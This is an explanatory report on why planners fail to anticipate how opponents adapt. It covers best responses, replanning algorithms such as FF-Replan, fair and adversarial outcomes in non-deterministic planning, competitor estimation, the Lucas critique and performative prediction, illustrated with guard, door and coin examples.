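# Reacting to a threat and modelling an adversary: why planners fail to foresee how people adapt

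## What separates reacting from modelling an adversary

Planning means choosing actions by predicting their results. Much of what upsets plans, such as bad weather, would happen whatever the plan was, but people may change what they do because of the plan. Burglars look for houses without alarms, and taxpayers rearrange their affairs around a new tax. Game theory, automated planning (the branch of artificial intelligence that computes sequences of actions) and security studies have all examined this difference, largely using separate terms.

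Here, a *planner* is any person, organisation or program that chooses actions by predicting their results. An *opponent* is another agent whose choices affect the planner's result. An opponent need not be hostile, and *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) uses the word for any other agent, friendly or not. An *adversary* is an opponent whose interests conflict with the planner's. A *policy* is a rule that says what to do in each situation.

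A *best response* is the policy that does best against a given policy of the opponent. If u(s, t) is what an agent gets by following policy s while the other follows t, then s* is a best response to t when u(s*, t) ≥ u(s, t) for every policy s the agent could choose. In an *equilibrium*, each agent's policy is a best response to the others', so no agent gains by changing only its own policy. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues point out that a game may have several equilibria and that people in experiments often depart from equilibrium, so an equilibrium is not automatically a forecast.

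The definition of a best response holds t fixed while s varies. That suits an agent that moves second or cannot influence the other side. An agent that commits to a policy first, where the other can see it, faces a harder problem because t will depend on the s it picks. Game theorists call the agent that commits first the *leader* and the agent that responds the *follower*. *Anticipatory Counterplanning* (Pozanco, E-Martín and colleagues, 2022) summarises the usual security version, in which the defender leads, the attacker follows, and the solution minimises the defender's loss on the assumption that the attacker replies as well as possible.

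A *reactive planner* responds to what has happened and does not predict how the opponent will respond to its plan. A planner can instead use a *strategic model*, a prediction of the opponent's behaviour that changes when the planner's own policy changes. Such a model is meant to predict *adaptation*, the change in the opponent's behaviour that the planner's behaviour causes. Many models of opponents are not strategic in this sense. Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, define a model as a function that takes some part of the observed history and returns a prediction about the other agent. Such a function can be detailed and accurate about the past and still give the same forecast whatever the planner intends to do next.

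### A guard, an intruder and two doors

Each night a guard covers one of two doors, and an intruder tries one. If they pick the same door, the guard loses nothing. If they pick different doors, the guard loses 9 when the intruder enters through door A and 3 when the intruder enters through door B. The two choose at the same time, and in the morning the guard learns which door the intruder tried.

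The obvious reactive policy is to guard the door the intruder tried last. It requires no model of the intruder, and it works very well against some intruders. An intruder who always tries door B gets in at most once, on the first night, because the guard covers B from then on.

If the intruder alternates between the doors, every attempt succeeds, because the guard is always at the door that was tried the night before. The losses run 9, 3, 9, 3, an average of 6 a night. Alternating is also the intruder's best response to this guard, since repeating a door wastes a night. A guard who stayed at door A all year would lose 3 a night to an intruder who went to B each time, half as much as the guard who follows the last attempt.

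### Four assumptions about the opposition

What the guard ought to do depends on what the guard takes the intruder to be, and there are four broad possibilities.

In the simplest case, the intruder picks A with a fixed probability q each night, regardless of what happened before. The average nightly loss is then 3(1 − q) if the guard covers A and 9q if the guard covers B, so the guard should stay at A whenever q is above one quarter. If the intruder tosses a fair coin, the average loss from staying at A is 1.5 a night. Covering the door the intruder tried last raises it to 3, because last night's toss doesn't help predict tonight's and the policy sends the guard to B half the time.

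A guard may instead assume that the intruder follows a fixed pattern, which the guard can learn and which does not depend on the guard's actions. If the intruder alternates between doors out of habit, a guard who has noticed this can be at the right door every night and lose nothing. Albrecht and Stone report that early methods for modelling other agents assumed fixed behaviour to avoid the complexity of tracking and predicting change.

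The guard can instead assume that the intruder will respond to the guard's policy, and work out that response for each available policy. If the guard covers whichever door the intruder used last, the intruder alternates between doors and the guard loses 6. If the guard always covers B, the intruder goes to A and the guard loses 9. If the guard always covers A, the intruder goes to B and the guard loses 3, the smallest loss of the three. A guard who chooses at random with suitable odds does better still.

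Finally, the intruder may have a model of the guard. The intruder can then guess how the guard thinks and act on that guess before seeing any policy, and can also try to influence the guard's thinking. If the guard is known to learn intruders' habits, the intruder might try B for a month, gain little, and then go to A once the guard has settled at B. A guard who assumes the intruder has a fixed habit would mistake that month of bait for evidence of the habit. A guard who suspects bait has to consider what the intruder expects the guard to suspect, and so on.

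The table gives the guard's average loss per night over a long run, for three policies and four intruders.

| Guard's policy | Intruder always tries B | Intruder alternates by habit | Intruder tosses a coin | Intruder plays a best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover the door tried last | 0 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Always cover A | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Alternate in step with the habit | 1.5 | 0 | 3 | 6 |

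No policy is best in every column. The two policies that use the intruder's past behaviour lose 0 when the intruder's habit suits them, but both lose 6 to an intruder who responds.

The border between habit and response is not always sharp. Tit-for-tat, a well-known strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. In each round of this game, a player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues class tit-for-tat as stationary because its rule never changes. But its moves depend on the planner's, so a planner who defects will meet defection. A planner needs to know whether the opponent would act differently under a different plan, and tit-for-tat would, so it belongs with the responders. It is easy to plan for because its response to a given move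 is always the same.

The survey by Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sorts learning algorithms into five groups of increasing sophistication, but strategic modelling does not increase steadily from one group to the next. The first group ignores changes in the opponent. The second forgets old observations to keep up with recent ones. The third optimises against a class of opponent specified in advance by the designer, such as one that always tries to minimise the learner's reward. The fourth learns explicit models of the opponent, and some of its algorithms can recognise an old strategy when the opponent returns to it. The survey lists as a limitation that this group does not account for an opponent who reasons about the learner. Only the fifth group, which the survey calls theory of mind, treats the opponent as modelling the learner. However, an algorithm in the third group can contain a strategic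 model that is not based on any observation of the opponent. Traditional chess programs, as Albrecht and Stone describe them, work this way, choosing moves against a worst-case, foolproof opponent regardless of who is playing.

### Foresight with the opponent held fixed

A planner can look far ahead and still fail to model the adversary. The guard who has spotted the alternating habit can write a rota for the whole year, guarding A on odd nights and B on even ones. An intruder who learns the rota tries B on odd nights and A on even ones, and the guard again loses 6 a night. Like the earlier policy, which used only the last attempt, the rota fails because it doesn't allow for the intruder's reply.

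Pozanco and colleagues give an example from automated planning in which a police patrol tries to stop a fugitive from leaving a city by bus, train or plane, without knowing which. An earlier algorithm kept the patrol still until the fugitive's movements revealed the destination, by which time it was often too late. The new algorithm moves the patrol at once. For each possible destination, it finds the *landmarks*, facts that must hold at some point in every successful escape (a certain street being open, say), and keeps those the patrol could still undo in time. It then sends the patrol towards the *centroid*, the position with the lowest average distance to those landmarks, giving more weight to landmarks that several destinations share. In one illustration, three central squares lie on the way to both the bus and the train, so each gets a weight of 2/9, compared with 1/9 for each station.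 The patrol takes one step towards the middle. When the fugitive then goes north, which makes the airport unlikely, the patrol is close enough to block the road, whereas no plan would have worked if it had stood still.

The experiments used 100 random problems in each of four domains. Anticipation raised the share of opponents stopped from 0.3 to 0.5 in the police domain, from 0.3 to 0.7 in a block-stacking task, and from 0.7 to 0.9 in a contest between two employers over graduates. In a game about Mars rovers, the share rose only from 0.7 to 0.8, which was within the reported spread, and heading for a randomly chosen candidate goal worked as well as heading for the centroid.

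Foresight helps, at least in these problems, but the fugitive in them never adapts. Pozanco and colleagues assume that the opponent's goal and plan "will not change during the counterplanning episode". In the experiments, they computed the opponent's optimal plan beforehand and ran it against the patrol's, so no fugitive sees the patrol moving towards the centre and turns back for the airport. They acknowledge that moving to the centre would have been a bad choice if the airport had been the real goal, and they leave deliberately deceptive opponents to future work.

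The reverse combination also exists. *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning* (Kott and Ownby, 2015) describes CADET, a mid-2000s program that expanded a US Army commander's outline of a ground operation into a detailed battle plan. Using rules supplied by experts, it added a likely enemy reaction to a friendly action, then a counteraction. For instance, if one unit was to pass through another's defensive line, the program checked for enemy artillery within range and added an enemy barrage to the plan, followed by a response. It did not compare alternative moves or revise its choices.

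Nine officers graded CADET's plans and human staff plans without knowing which were which. CADET averaged 4.2 out of 10 and the staffs 4.4, with a standard deviation of about 2. CADET's plans seemed to the reviewers to parry enemy actions several moves ahead, but Kott and Ownby call this impression "largely an illusion", since the program only worked backwards from key events that a human had already laid down. The officers were also judging plans on paper, so their grades measure how the plans looked to professionals, not how they would have fared against an enemy who was trying to win. Still, unlike the police patrol, CADET predicts different enemy actions when the friendly plan changes, even though it does no look-ahead. How far a planner looks ahead is separate from whether its forecast of the opponent depends on its own plan, and the second property is the one that marks a strategic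 model.

### Carbonell's counterplanning

Classical automated planning starts from a state of the world, a goal and a list of actions. Each action has effects, and preconditions that must hold before the planner can take it. The planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal. In the basic version, only the planner's own actions change the world. In *The Counterplanning Process*, Carbonell (1979) built an early computer model of planning against obstruction, arguing that existing models of decision-making had not focused on several parties scheming to thwart one another. He gave the other actors their own goals and plans, ranked the goals by importance, and let the planner reason about both.

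He distinguished two kinds of counterplanning. In the *obstructive* kind, one actor tries to stop another from reaching a goal, either by making the goal impossible or by blocking one plan after another. In the *constructive* kind, an actor pursues a goal despite someone else's attempts to block it. In his example, a prison guard who does not know a prisoner's escape plan, and cannot find it out, asks what he would do in the prisoner's place. If the answer is to steal the key, he keeps the keys out of reach, then watches for a new plan or a way round the obstacle. If he can think of no likely plan, he falls back on a general precaution, such as a pointed gun. The prisoner can ask why the guard is in his way, and offer a bribe if the reason is money. Either side may give up if the goal is not worth the effort.

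Carbonell found that about forty rules of this sort covered most of the conflicts he considered. Some contain a small strategic model. Under one, an actor threatens something the opponent values more than the goal in dispute, and expects the opponent to drop that goal to protect the other. The guard's procedure mixes modelling with reacting. He predicts the prisoner's first plan by imagination, but waits to see what a prisoner without a key would try next instead of working it out in advance.

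The rules ran inside POLITICS, a program that read short accounts of international conflicts and answered questions about them from a chosen ideological standpoint. Its model of an American conservative listed world domination as the main Soviet goal. Using this model, the program concluded that the Soviet Union would try to take over the Panama Canal if the United States gave it up, and that Congress should vote against the treaty. Its model of an American liberal listed keeping the peace as the main goal of both powers. The program reasoned the same way in both cases, so its forecast of Soviet actions depended heavily on the goals the programmer had typed in.

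Carbonell also saw that predicting a countermove takes far more search than explaining one. A program predicting how Arab states would respond to American support for Israel in the 1973 war would have to generate a vast number of possible countermoves, but it could explain the oil embargo afterwards by matching that one action to a rule, in this case the rule about threatening a more important goal. He remarked that hardly anyone had expected the embargo, though almost everyone understood the reasons once it came. He had no survey of forecasts to support this remark, but the difference in the amount of search doesn't depend on whether the remark is true.

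## How a replanning agent treats its opponent as part of the world

Carbonell gave every actor in his program goals and plans, but the standard model for planning under uncertainty, the *Markov decision process* (MDP), has only one actor. An MDP has a set of states, the actions available in each state, a reward for each step, and a table of *transition probabilities*, in which P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. The planner looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. The table has to account for everything the planner doesn't control, whether that is the wind or a rival's actions.

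### How the table absorbs an opponent

Suppose the next state depends on the planner's action a and on an opponent's action b, and the opponent picks b in state s with probability π(b | s). Averaging over b gives

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b).

The opponent no longer appears on the left-hand side of the equation. *Robust sequential decision-making in adversarial environments* (Ružejnikov and Guy, 2026) describes this as the environment's dynamics absorbing the adversary's decision rule. If the rule π is fixed, averaging over the opponent's actions does no harm, and a planner that solves the MDP finds a best response to the opponent.

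Suppose a visitor wants to get through a door that opens on 20% of attempts. The planner's MDP records the probability of the door opening as 0.2, whether the hinge is stiff or a guard holds the door shut four times in five. Now suppose the guard learns the visitor's policy in advance. The guard holds the door shut against a visitor who plans to keep trying, but not against one who will try once and leave. The correct probability is then 0 for the first policy and 1 for the second. The MDP stores only one probability for the door opening, so the planner uses it to evaluate both policies.

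An MDP can represent some reactions. If the state records the planner's last move, the table can include an opponent who copies that move, as tit-for-tat does. If the state counts attempts, it can include a guard who turns stubborn after the third. Both opponents react to past moves under a rule the modeller wrote in advance. An MDP can't represent a guard whose rule would change with the visitor's policy, because π depends on the state and not on the planner's policy.

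### FF-Replan

A planner that solves an MDP at least takes the probabilities of different outcomes into account. *Replanning* means planning on a simplified model, which can leave out even those probabilities, and making a new plan whenever the outcome differs from the prediction. The best-known example is *FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007), which is built around FF, a fast planner for problems in which every action has a single certain result.

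1. Rewrite the problem so that every action has a certain outcome.
2. Call FF to find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal in the rewritten problem, and store the planned action for each state along the way.
3. Take the first action and observe the state that results.
4. If there is a stored action for that state, take it. Otherwise, treat the state as a new starting point and go back to step 2.

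Yoon and colleagues tried two ways of doing the first step. The *single-outcome* version keeps only the most likely result of each action. The *all-outcomes* version splits each action into one action per possible result, as though the planner could choose the result.

The visitor's door will most likely stay shut on any attempt, so the single-outcome version finds no way in and never tries. The all-outcomes version has an action that amounts to "try the door and it opens", and plans to use it. After each failed attempt, the visitor is back in a state for which the program has a stored action, so it tries again. Teichteil-Königsbuch, Infantes and Kuter call FF-Replan a reactive planning algorithm, and it is reactive in this report's sense too.

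The first International Probabilistic Planning Competition took place in 2004. A server sent each program a starting state and a goal, then simulated the outcome of every action the program chose. Each program had fifteen minutes to make up to thirty attempts at each problem. Most entrants solved MDPs, but the single-outcome version of FF-Replan won. It did especially well at stacking blocks and delivering boxes, where a failed action means a dropped block or a truck in the wrong city, and the program can continue from there.

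FF-Replan did not enter the 2006 competition. Yoon and colleagues, one of whom, Givan, had helped to run the competition, tested the all-outcomes version on the competition's 135 problems, so the results are unofficial. The program reached the goal in about 77% of trials, averaged over the nine domains, against about 54% for FPG, the official winner. It beat FPG in eight domains, and in five of those it beat every entrant.

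The weak results came mostly from problems with *dead ends*, states from which no sequence of actions leads to the goal. The table shows how many of thirty trials succeeded on four problems from 2004. Yoon and colleagues later ran the all-outcomes version on these problems.

| Problem (2004) | Single-outcome | All-outcomes | Best other planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploding blocks | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Driving, with spare tyres on one route only | 7 | 7 | 30 |
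| Towers of Hanoi, with a risky two-disc move | 0 | 11 | 17 |
| Air travel, where each step rarely completes | 0 | 30 | 30 |

In the driving problem, there is a small chance of a flat tyre on each stretch of road, and a car with a flat and no spare is stuck for good. The single-outcome version plans as if tyres never go flat. The all-outcomes version includes flat tyres in its model, but FF can always choose the action in which the tyre holds. Nothing in either version favours the route with the spares, but another entrant reached the goal every time. In the air travel problem, as with the visitor's door, success is never the most likely result of an attempt, so the single-outcome version finds no solution.

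Dead ends are also a problem for MDP theory. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld point out in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* that the widely used goal-based MDP model assumes the goal can be reached from every state, so it can't represent a flight in which the aeroplane might crash in a storm.

How strongly the two competitions support replanning depends on the problems the organisers set. In 2006, FF-Replan also came first in three of the five domains with dead ends. This is weak evidence that dead ends matter less than one would think, because Yoon and colleagues found that the exploding-blocks problems were much easier that year, that many of the tyre problems needed no careful choice of route, and that their program seemed to have been lucky on the others. They concluded that most competition problems did not test the full difficulty of planning under uncertainty, and suggested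 that future organisers use a replanner to help design problems on which replanners do badly.

### Little and Thiébaux's conditions

*Probabilistic planning vs replanning* (Little and Thiébaux, 2007) describes the conditions under which a planner that ignores probabilities must do worse than one that uses them. It calls problems that meet these conditions "probabilistically interesting". A 2018 blog post, *Probabilistically interesting planning problems*, explains the conditions in plain language.

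First, more than one path must lead from the start to the goal. Second, where the paths divide, the planner must have a choice of actions that give different chances of ending up on each path. If chance alone determines which path is taken, a better planner has no advantage. Third, there must be a dead end that the planner can avoid, but not trivially. At some state on the way to the goal, there must be two actions that might both still lead there, one with a higher risk of the dead end.

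The smallest example is a person stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. If the person calls for help, someone will certainly put the ladder back. Climbing down without it carries a 40% chance of a fatal fall. A planner that keeps only the most likely outcome of each action treats the climb as safe, and it climbs because that plan is shorter than calling for help. A planner that treats every outcome as available and looks for the shortest plan also climbs. A third method gives each outcome a weight equal to the negative logarithm of its probability, so the plan with the lowest total weight is the single most probable route to the goal. The climb then has a weight of −ln 0.6, about 0.51, and the certain rescue has a weight of 0, so this planner calls for help. The third method still fails on many other problems, partly because a policy that can reach the goal along several moderately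 likely routes may be safer overall than the policy containing the single most likely route.

In *Compact Policies for Fully-Observable Non-Deterministic Planning as SAT*, Geffner and Geffner (2018) argue that the third condition is a problem only for planners like FF-Replan, which act as they plan and can't go back. A replanner that works everything out before acting can discover that a plan runs into a dead end, rule it out and look for another. Such a planner struggles when there are many *misleading plans*, which look short and good but cannot be completed into a full policy. They give the example of a short road with spare tyres everywhere except at the last three stops, and a much longer road with spares everywhere. If the driver can pick up and drop spares along the way, the number of misleading plans grows exponentially with the length of the short road, because each pointless way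 of moving tyres around counts as another plan. On such problems, a leading replanner did much worse than a planner that reasons about all the outcomes together.

A replanner can also be made to account for probabilities. Yoon and colleagues simulated each available action many times, used FF-Replan to finish each run, and chose the action with the best average result. In a prototype test on the 2006 exploding-blocks problems, this improved on plain FF-Replan by a significant margin. On the roof, it would have detected the 40% risk. But the simulator draws the falls from the same fixed table, so the method doesn't help if someone at the bottom of the wall can decide whether the climber falls.

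### Fair and adversarial outcomes

Another branch of planning, called *fully observable non-deterministic* (FOND) planning, considers all the possible results of an action without giving them probabilities. F(a, s) is the set of states that might follow action a in state s, and the planner can always see which state it is in. Following a policy can therefore lead to many different sequences of states, called *trajectories*. A trajectory is *maximal* if it ends at a goal, ends at a state where the policy has no usable action, or never ends.

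Rodriguez, Bonet and colleagues (2021) give the usual definitions of two kinds of solution in *Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions*. A policy is a *strong* solution if every maximal trajectory reaches a goal. It is a *strong-cyclic* solution if, from every state the policy can reach, the policy can still reach a goal. A strong-cyclic solution may therefore revisit states.

An action is *fair* if, whenever a state comes up infinitely often and the planner takes that action there each time, each possible next state also follows infinitely often. An *adversarial* action can produce any sequence of its possible results, including the same bad one every time. Rodriguez and colleagues prove that a policy is strong-cyclic exactly when it reaches the goal on every trajectory possible if all actions are fair, and strong exactly when it does so if all actions are adversarial.

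The adversarial half follows from the definitions, since no trajectory is ruled out. For the fair half, suppose the policy is strong-cyclic and some fair trajectory never ends. Because there are finitely many states, the trajectory visits some of them infinitely often, and by fairness it also visits every state reachable from them. One of those states is a goal, where the trajectory would have ended, which is a contradiction. Conversely, if the policy is not strong-cyclic, it can reach a state from which it cannot reach a goal, so a fair trajectory through that state never reaches one.

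In *Qualitative Numerical Planning*, Bonet and Geffner (2019) describe strong solutions as winning strategies against an adversary and strong-cyclic solutions as winning strategies against nature. They also note that the strong-cyclic policies are those that reach the goal with probability 1 in an MDP with the same possible transitions, whatever the exact probabilities are.

The visitor's door shows how much depends on the assumption. Each attempt leaves the visitor either outside or inside, and the policy is to keep trying until the door opens. This policy is strong-cyclic, because it is always possible to get inside from outside. It is not strong, because one of its trajectories is to stay outside forever. If the door has a stiff hinge and each attempt independently succeeds 20% of the time, that trajectory has probability zero. The visitor needs five attempts on average, and the chance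 of still being outside after twenty is about 1%. If a guard controls the door and wants to keep the visitor out, the visitor will stay outside forever. The policy and the list of possible outcomes are the same in both cases, so a planner that has only those cannot tell whether it faces a stiff hinge or a guard.

### What it costs to assume the worst

Labelling an outcome adversarial reintroduces a simple strategic model. The predicted result depends on the plan because the imagined adversary picks whatever harms that plan most, much as in chess programs designed to play against a perfect opponent. This adversary has no other goals, and it never loses interest, makes a mistake or quits.

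Suppose each attempt at the door takes a minute, and the visitor can also walk round to an unguarded side entrance in twelve. A planner that minimises the worst-case time sends the visitor round at once. If the door is only stiff, trying until it opens would take five minutes on average, seven fewer than walking round. A visitor who tries up to five times before walking round is also sure to get in. This takes about 7.3 minutes on average if the door is stiff and 17 if a guard is holding it. Both policies are strong solutions, so the definition of a strong solution does not by itself require the most cautious one. If there is no side entrance, no strong solution exists. A strong planner then reports that the problem has no solution, even though an attempt takes a minute and might work.

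The worst case can also be worse than anything a real opponent could bring about. Suppose there are two doors, and the guard can hold only one and has to choose it without seeing which the visitor will try. A visitor who tosses a coin before each attempt gets in at least half the time, whatever the guard does. *Concurrent Reachability Games*, a paper on games in which both sides move at once, distinguishes reaching a target surely, on every possible run, from reaching it almost surely, with probability 1. The coin-tossing visitor gets in almost surely but not surely, since the guard could guess right for ever. If a modeller describes both doors to a strong planner as adversarial, the planner finds no solution, because it assumes that the outcome can depend on the door the visitor has just picked, even though the guard has to choose without knowing it.

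Labelling every action adversarial or every action fair is often too crude. Geffner and Geffner's planner accepts both kinds in one problem, an approach they call *dual FOND planning*. For example, a building might have a guarded front door and a stiff back gate, either of which may fail to open on any attempt. If the modeller labels both adversarial, no plan exists. If the modeller labels both fair, the planner may choose the front door, and the agent may keep trying it without ever getting in. If the door is labelled adversarial and the gate fair, every solution relies on the gate.

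Rodriguez and colleagues go further and let the modeller state conditions for fairness. An assumption written A/B means that the actions in set A are fair on any trajectory where the planner takes the actions in set B only finitely often. For example, removing blocks from a pile will eventually clear it, provided the planner doesn't keep putting blocks back. If B is empty, the actions in A are fair unconditionally, and an action that appears in no such assumption is adversarial. One program can therefore handle both standard kinds of problem and mixtures of them.

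For all these planners, a person has to decide beforehand which outcomes are fair. The planners don't predict from the guard's interests whether the guard will hold the door, and they have no label for a guard who holds it only when that is worth the effort.

### Estimating what a competitor will do

A planner can estimate what a rival is likely to do, which is a middle course between treating the rival's actions as chance and assuming the worst case. *Competing for Resources* (Chrpa, Rytíř and colleagues, 2022) studies two agents that compete for things only one of them can have, such as two taxi companies after the same passengers or two fleets of drones collecting the same resources. Each side makes its whole plan in advance and can't replan. A taxi company gets a passenger only by arriving first, so its rival's plan acts as a set of deadlines.

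The method builds possible plans for the rival one pick-up at a time. It estimates the earliest time the rival could make each remaining pick-up, chooses one at random with a mild preference for early ones, updates the rival's position, and repeats. For example, if three pick-ups are possible at times 3, 4 and 5, their chances of being chosen are about 38%, 33% and 29%. Running this process many times produces a set of rival plans, each with a probability.

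These probabilities become costs. In the paper's example, missing one resource costs 100, and the rival collects it at time 3 with probability 0.6 or at time 7 with probability 0.4. Arriving before time 3 costs the drone nothing. Arriving between 3 and 7 costs 60, and after 7 costs 100. A tie counts as half a miss, so arriving at exactly 3 costs 30 and at exactly 7 costs 80. An ordinary planner then looks for the plan with the lowest total cost.

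Chrpa and colleagues tested this sampling method on eight drone problems and on five problems for each of two versions of the taxi game, all small, with at most three vehicles a side. They compared it with a naive planner, which minimises the time its own plan takes and ignores the rival, and with an equilibrium strategy. They found the equilibrium with Double Oracle, a method that repeatedly adds each side's best response to the other until neither can improve. Given enough samples, the estimated plans usually did about as well against the equilibrium strategy as the equilibrium strategy would. Against naive plans, the estimated plans did better than the equilibrium value on all but four of the eighteen problems. The naive planner took under a tenth of a second per problem. Sampling took 6 to 75 seconds with 256 samples, and Double Oracle took on average 9 to 53 times as long as sampling,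 depending on the number of samples.

The method gave less protection against a rival who knows the plan. Chrpa and colleagues measured *exploitability*, how much worse a policy does against its worst-case opponent than an equilibrium policy does. A single plan from the sampling method was as exploitable as a naive one in the drone problems, but less exploitable in the taxi problems. Choosing at random among ten plans from separate runs made the planner harder to exploit. The weakness arises because the method estimates the rival's timings only from the rival's own vehicles and the map, so the deadlines stay the same whichever plan the planner picks. Double Oracle does let each side respond to the other, which accounts for much of its extra computing time. Chrpa and colleagues reply that a rival who knows the method still can't predict the plan, because the sampling is random, which is a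 fair defence as long as the plan stays secret.

### Opponents who change the transitions

Ružejnikov and Guy put the opponent back into the MDP. They build on the *threatened Markov decision process*, which undoes the averaging described earlier. It keeps one table for the physics of the world, P(s′ | s, a, b), and a separate estimate of the adversary's rule, π(b | s). The planner and the adversary act at the same time, and the planner then sees what the adversary did. It counts how often the adversary has chosen each action in each state, turns the counts into probabilities, and plans as if those were correct. The published formula values later states as though the planner could see the adversary's action before choosing its best response, which makes the future look somewhat better than it is when both sides move at once.

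In tests, the planner played the Coin Game, in which two players on a seven-by-seven grid race for two coins and a player wins by taking both. Moves go astray 30% of the time, and in some versions a player can push the other away. Each match-up ran for 40,000 games and was repeated 1,000 times. Most games were draws. When the planner knew the game's physics but not how its opponent chose moves, it learned to beat simple opponents that always head for the nearest coin, and did almost as well as a planner that knew this rule from the start. When it had to learn the physics too, it did substantially worse than those opponents, which knew where the coins were.

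It still did better than two programs that learn by trial and error without a model of the physics, one that ignored the adversary and one that took the adversary's actions into account. The second learned more slowly than the first because it had many more combinations to learn about. The clearest wins over these programs came when Ružejnikov and Guy gave their planner the physics, which they say was the dominant factor. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for planning with a model than for the separate benefit of modelling the adversary.

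The estimate also relies on Ružejnikov and Guy's assumption that the adversary's rule becomes roughly constant as the two sides learn. They acknowledge that the planner adapts poorly to sudden changes late in learning, because new observations then have little effect on the estimate. For example, suppose the visitor at the door counts how often the guard opens, starting with one imaginary opening and one imaginary refusal, as their method does by default. After ten attempts and two openings, the estimate is 3/12, or 25%. If the guard then refuses ten times in a row, it falls to 3/22, about 14%. After 1,000 attempts and 200 openings, the same ten refusals only move it from 20.1% to 19.9%. Ružejnikov and Guy suggest gradually forgetting old observations, which would make the estimate adjust faster. But the visitor would still learn of the guard's new rule only by being refused, and the counts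 don't show what the guard would do if the visitor changed policy first.

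## Why past behaviour does not reveal the response to a new plan

A record of an opponent's behaviour covers only the policies the planner has already tried. Fort Knox, the United States gold depository, is a familiar example. Its guards keep thieves away, so nobody has ever robbed it, and its history includes no period without guards. That history therefore shows no link between the number of guards and the number of robberies, and an analyst who relied on it would recommend removing the guards to save their wages.

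### The Lucas critique

By the early 1970s, many economists were comparing possible government policies with *econometric models*, systems of equations whose numbers they estimated from past data. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, writes such a model as

y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, θ, e_t).

Here y_t is the state of the economy in period t, x_t covers taxes and other influences from outside the model, e_t is a random shock, and θ is the set of estimated numbers. To compare two tax policies, economists put each policy's future values of x into the equation and kept θ fixed. Lucas objected that θ sums up the decisions of households and firms, and that those decisions depend on the income, taxes and prices they expect. A new policy gives households and firms reason to change their expectations, so θ changes.

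In one of his examples, households spend a fixed share of their *permanent income*, the constant income that would be worth as much to them as the income they expect. In the past, some rises in income lasted and others didn't, so households judged what would last by averaging their recent incomes. An economist who fitted an equation to their behaviour would find, correctly, that spending rose slowly after income did. Suppose the government then announces a permanent supplement to income. If households discount the future by 5% a period and give the current period a weight of 40% in the average, the equation predicts that they will at first raise spending by only 43% of the eventual amount. But households that know the supplement is permanent will make the whole increase at once.

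The error can be much larger for temporary measures. Hall and Jorgenson had estimated how taxes affect investment, treating every tax change as permanent. But a government that fights a recession with a tax credit for new equipment wants firms to think the credit will end, so that they buy now and not later. In Lucas's model, switching the credit on raises the amount of equipment firms want in proportion to

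1 + r + (q − p)(1 − δ),

where r is the cost of capital and δ is the rate at which equipment wears out. If the credit is in force, p is the chance that it continues next year. If it isn't, q is the chance that the government introduces it next year. Lucas used r = 0.14 and δ = 0.15. If firms never expected the credit but think it will now last for ever (q = 0, p = 1), the expression equals 0.29. If the credit always lasts one year and stays away for five on average (q = 0.2, p = 0), it equals 1.31, about 4.5 times as much. Lucas meant this as an order of magnitude, and he expected that a more realistic delay in investment would bring it down somewhat.

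His best-known target was the *Phillips curve*, the observed tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation is high. In his model, each producer sees the price of its own goods but not the general price level, so it mistakes part of a general price rise for stronger demand for its own goods. Output is therefore above normal only when inflation is higher than producers expected. Suppose they expect 2%, and output rises by half a per cent for each percentage point of surprise. Output is then 1% above normal in years with 4% inflation and 1% below normal in years with none. The data show a stable trade-off, but a government that tries to exploit it by holding inflation at 4% gets no extra output once producers expect 4%.

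A model that forecasts well can still fail to predict the effects of a new policy. Lucas observed that forecasters regularly corrected their equations for recent errors, which kept short-term predictions accurate even as the parameters, θ, drifted. Someone choosing between policies can't make the same correction, because a new policy hasn't yet produced any errors to correct for.

Lucas argued from economic theory and worked examples, and did not measure how far θ had moved in practice. Keynesian economists later questioned whether the critique explained why unemployment and inflation both rose in the 1970s. Lucas saw some hope of forecasting people's response when the government follows a rule that they know and understand, but none when it makes an arbitrary series of unannounced decisions. He proposed estimating how θ depends on the rule. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in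 Macroeconometric Models* offers a way to do something similar with existing models, by letting people's expectations change with the policy in a simulation.

### Stable points and optimal points

Machine learning practitioners also routinely correct a model after each error, which they call retraining. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that change what they predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

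Let θ now stand for the adjustable numbers in a predictive model, and D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results when the planner uses that model. If ℓ(z; θ) is the loss on case z, the *performative risk* is the average loss on the cases the model itself brings about:

PR(θ) = E_{z∼D(θ)} ℓ(z; θ).

The model θ affects this quantity twice, through the cases that arise and through the loss on each case. Retraining adjusts only for the loss. It takes the cases that the last model produced and finds the model that would have done best on them:

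θ_{t+1} = argmin_θ E_{z∼D(θ_t)} ℓ(z; θ).

If this process settles, it reaches a *stable point*, a model that no other model outperforms on the cases that result from its use. An *optimal point* is a model with the lowest performative risk. Finding one requires accounting for how the cases would change under each alternative model.

A simplified version of an example from the paper shows the difference. A forecaster announces the chance that a coin will land heads, and the announcement changes that chance. The true chance is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. The loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, with heads counting as 1 and tails as 0. A forecaster who starts at 50% sees heads 70% of the time and raises the forecast to 70%. The coin then lands heads 74% of the time, so the next forecast is 74%, and later forecasts approach 75%.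 At this stable point, the forecast is exactly right and the average loss is 0.1875.

The optimal forecast is about 83%, where "optimal" means best for the forecaster, not for anyone the forecast affects. With that forecast, the coin lands heads only about 77% of the time, but the average loss falls to 0.1833. Overstating the chance of heads makes the coin more one-sided and so easier to predict. A planner who allows for the response may therefore do better with an inaccurate forecast.

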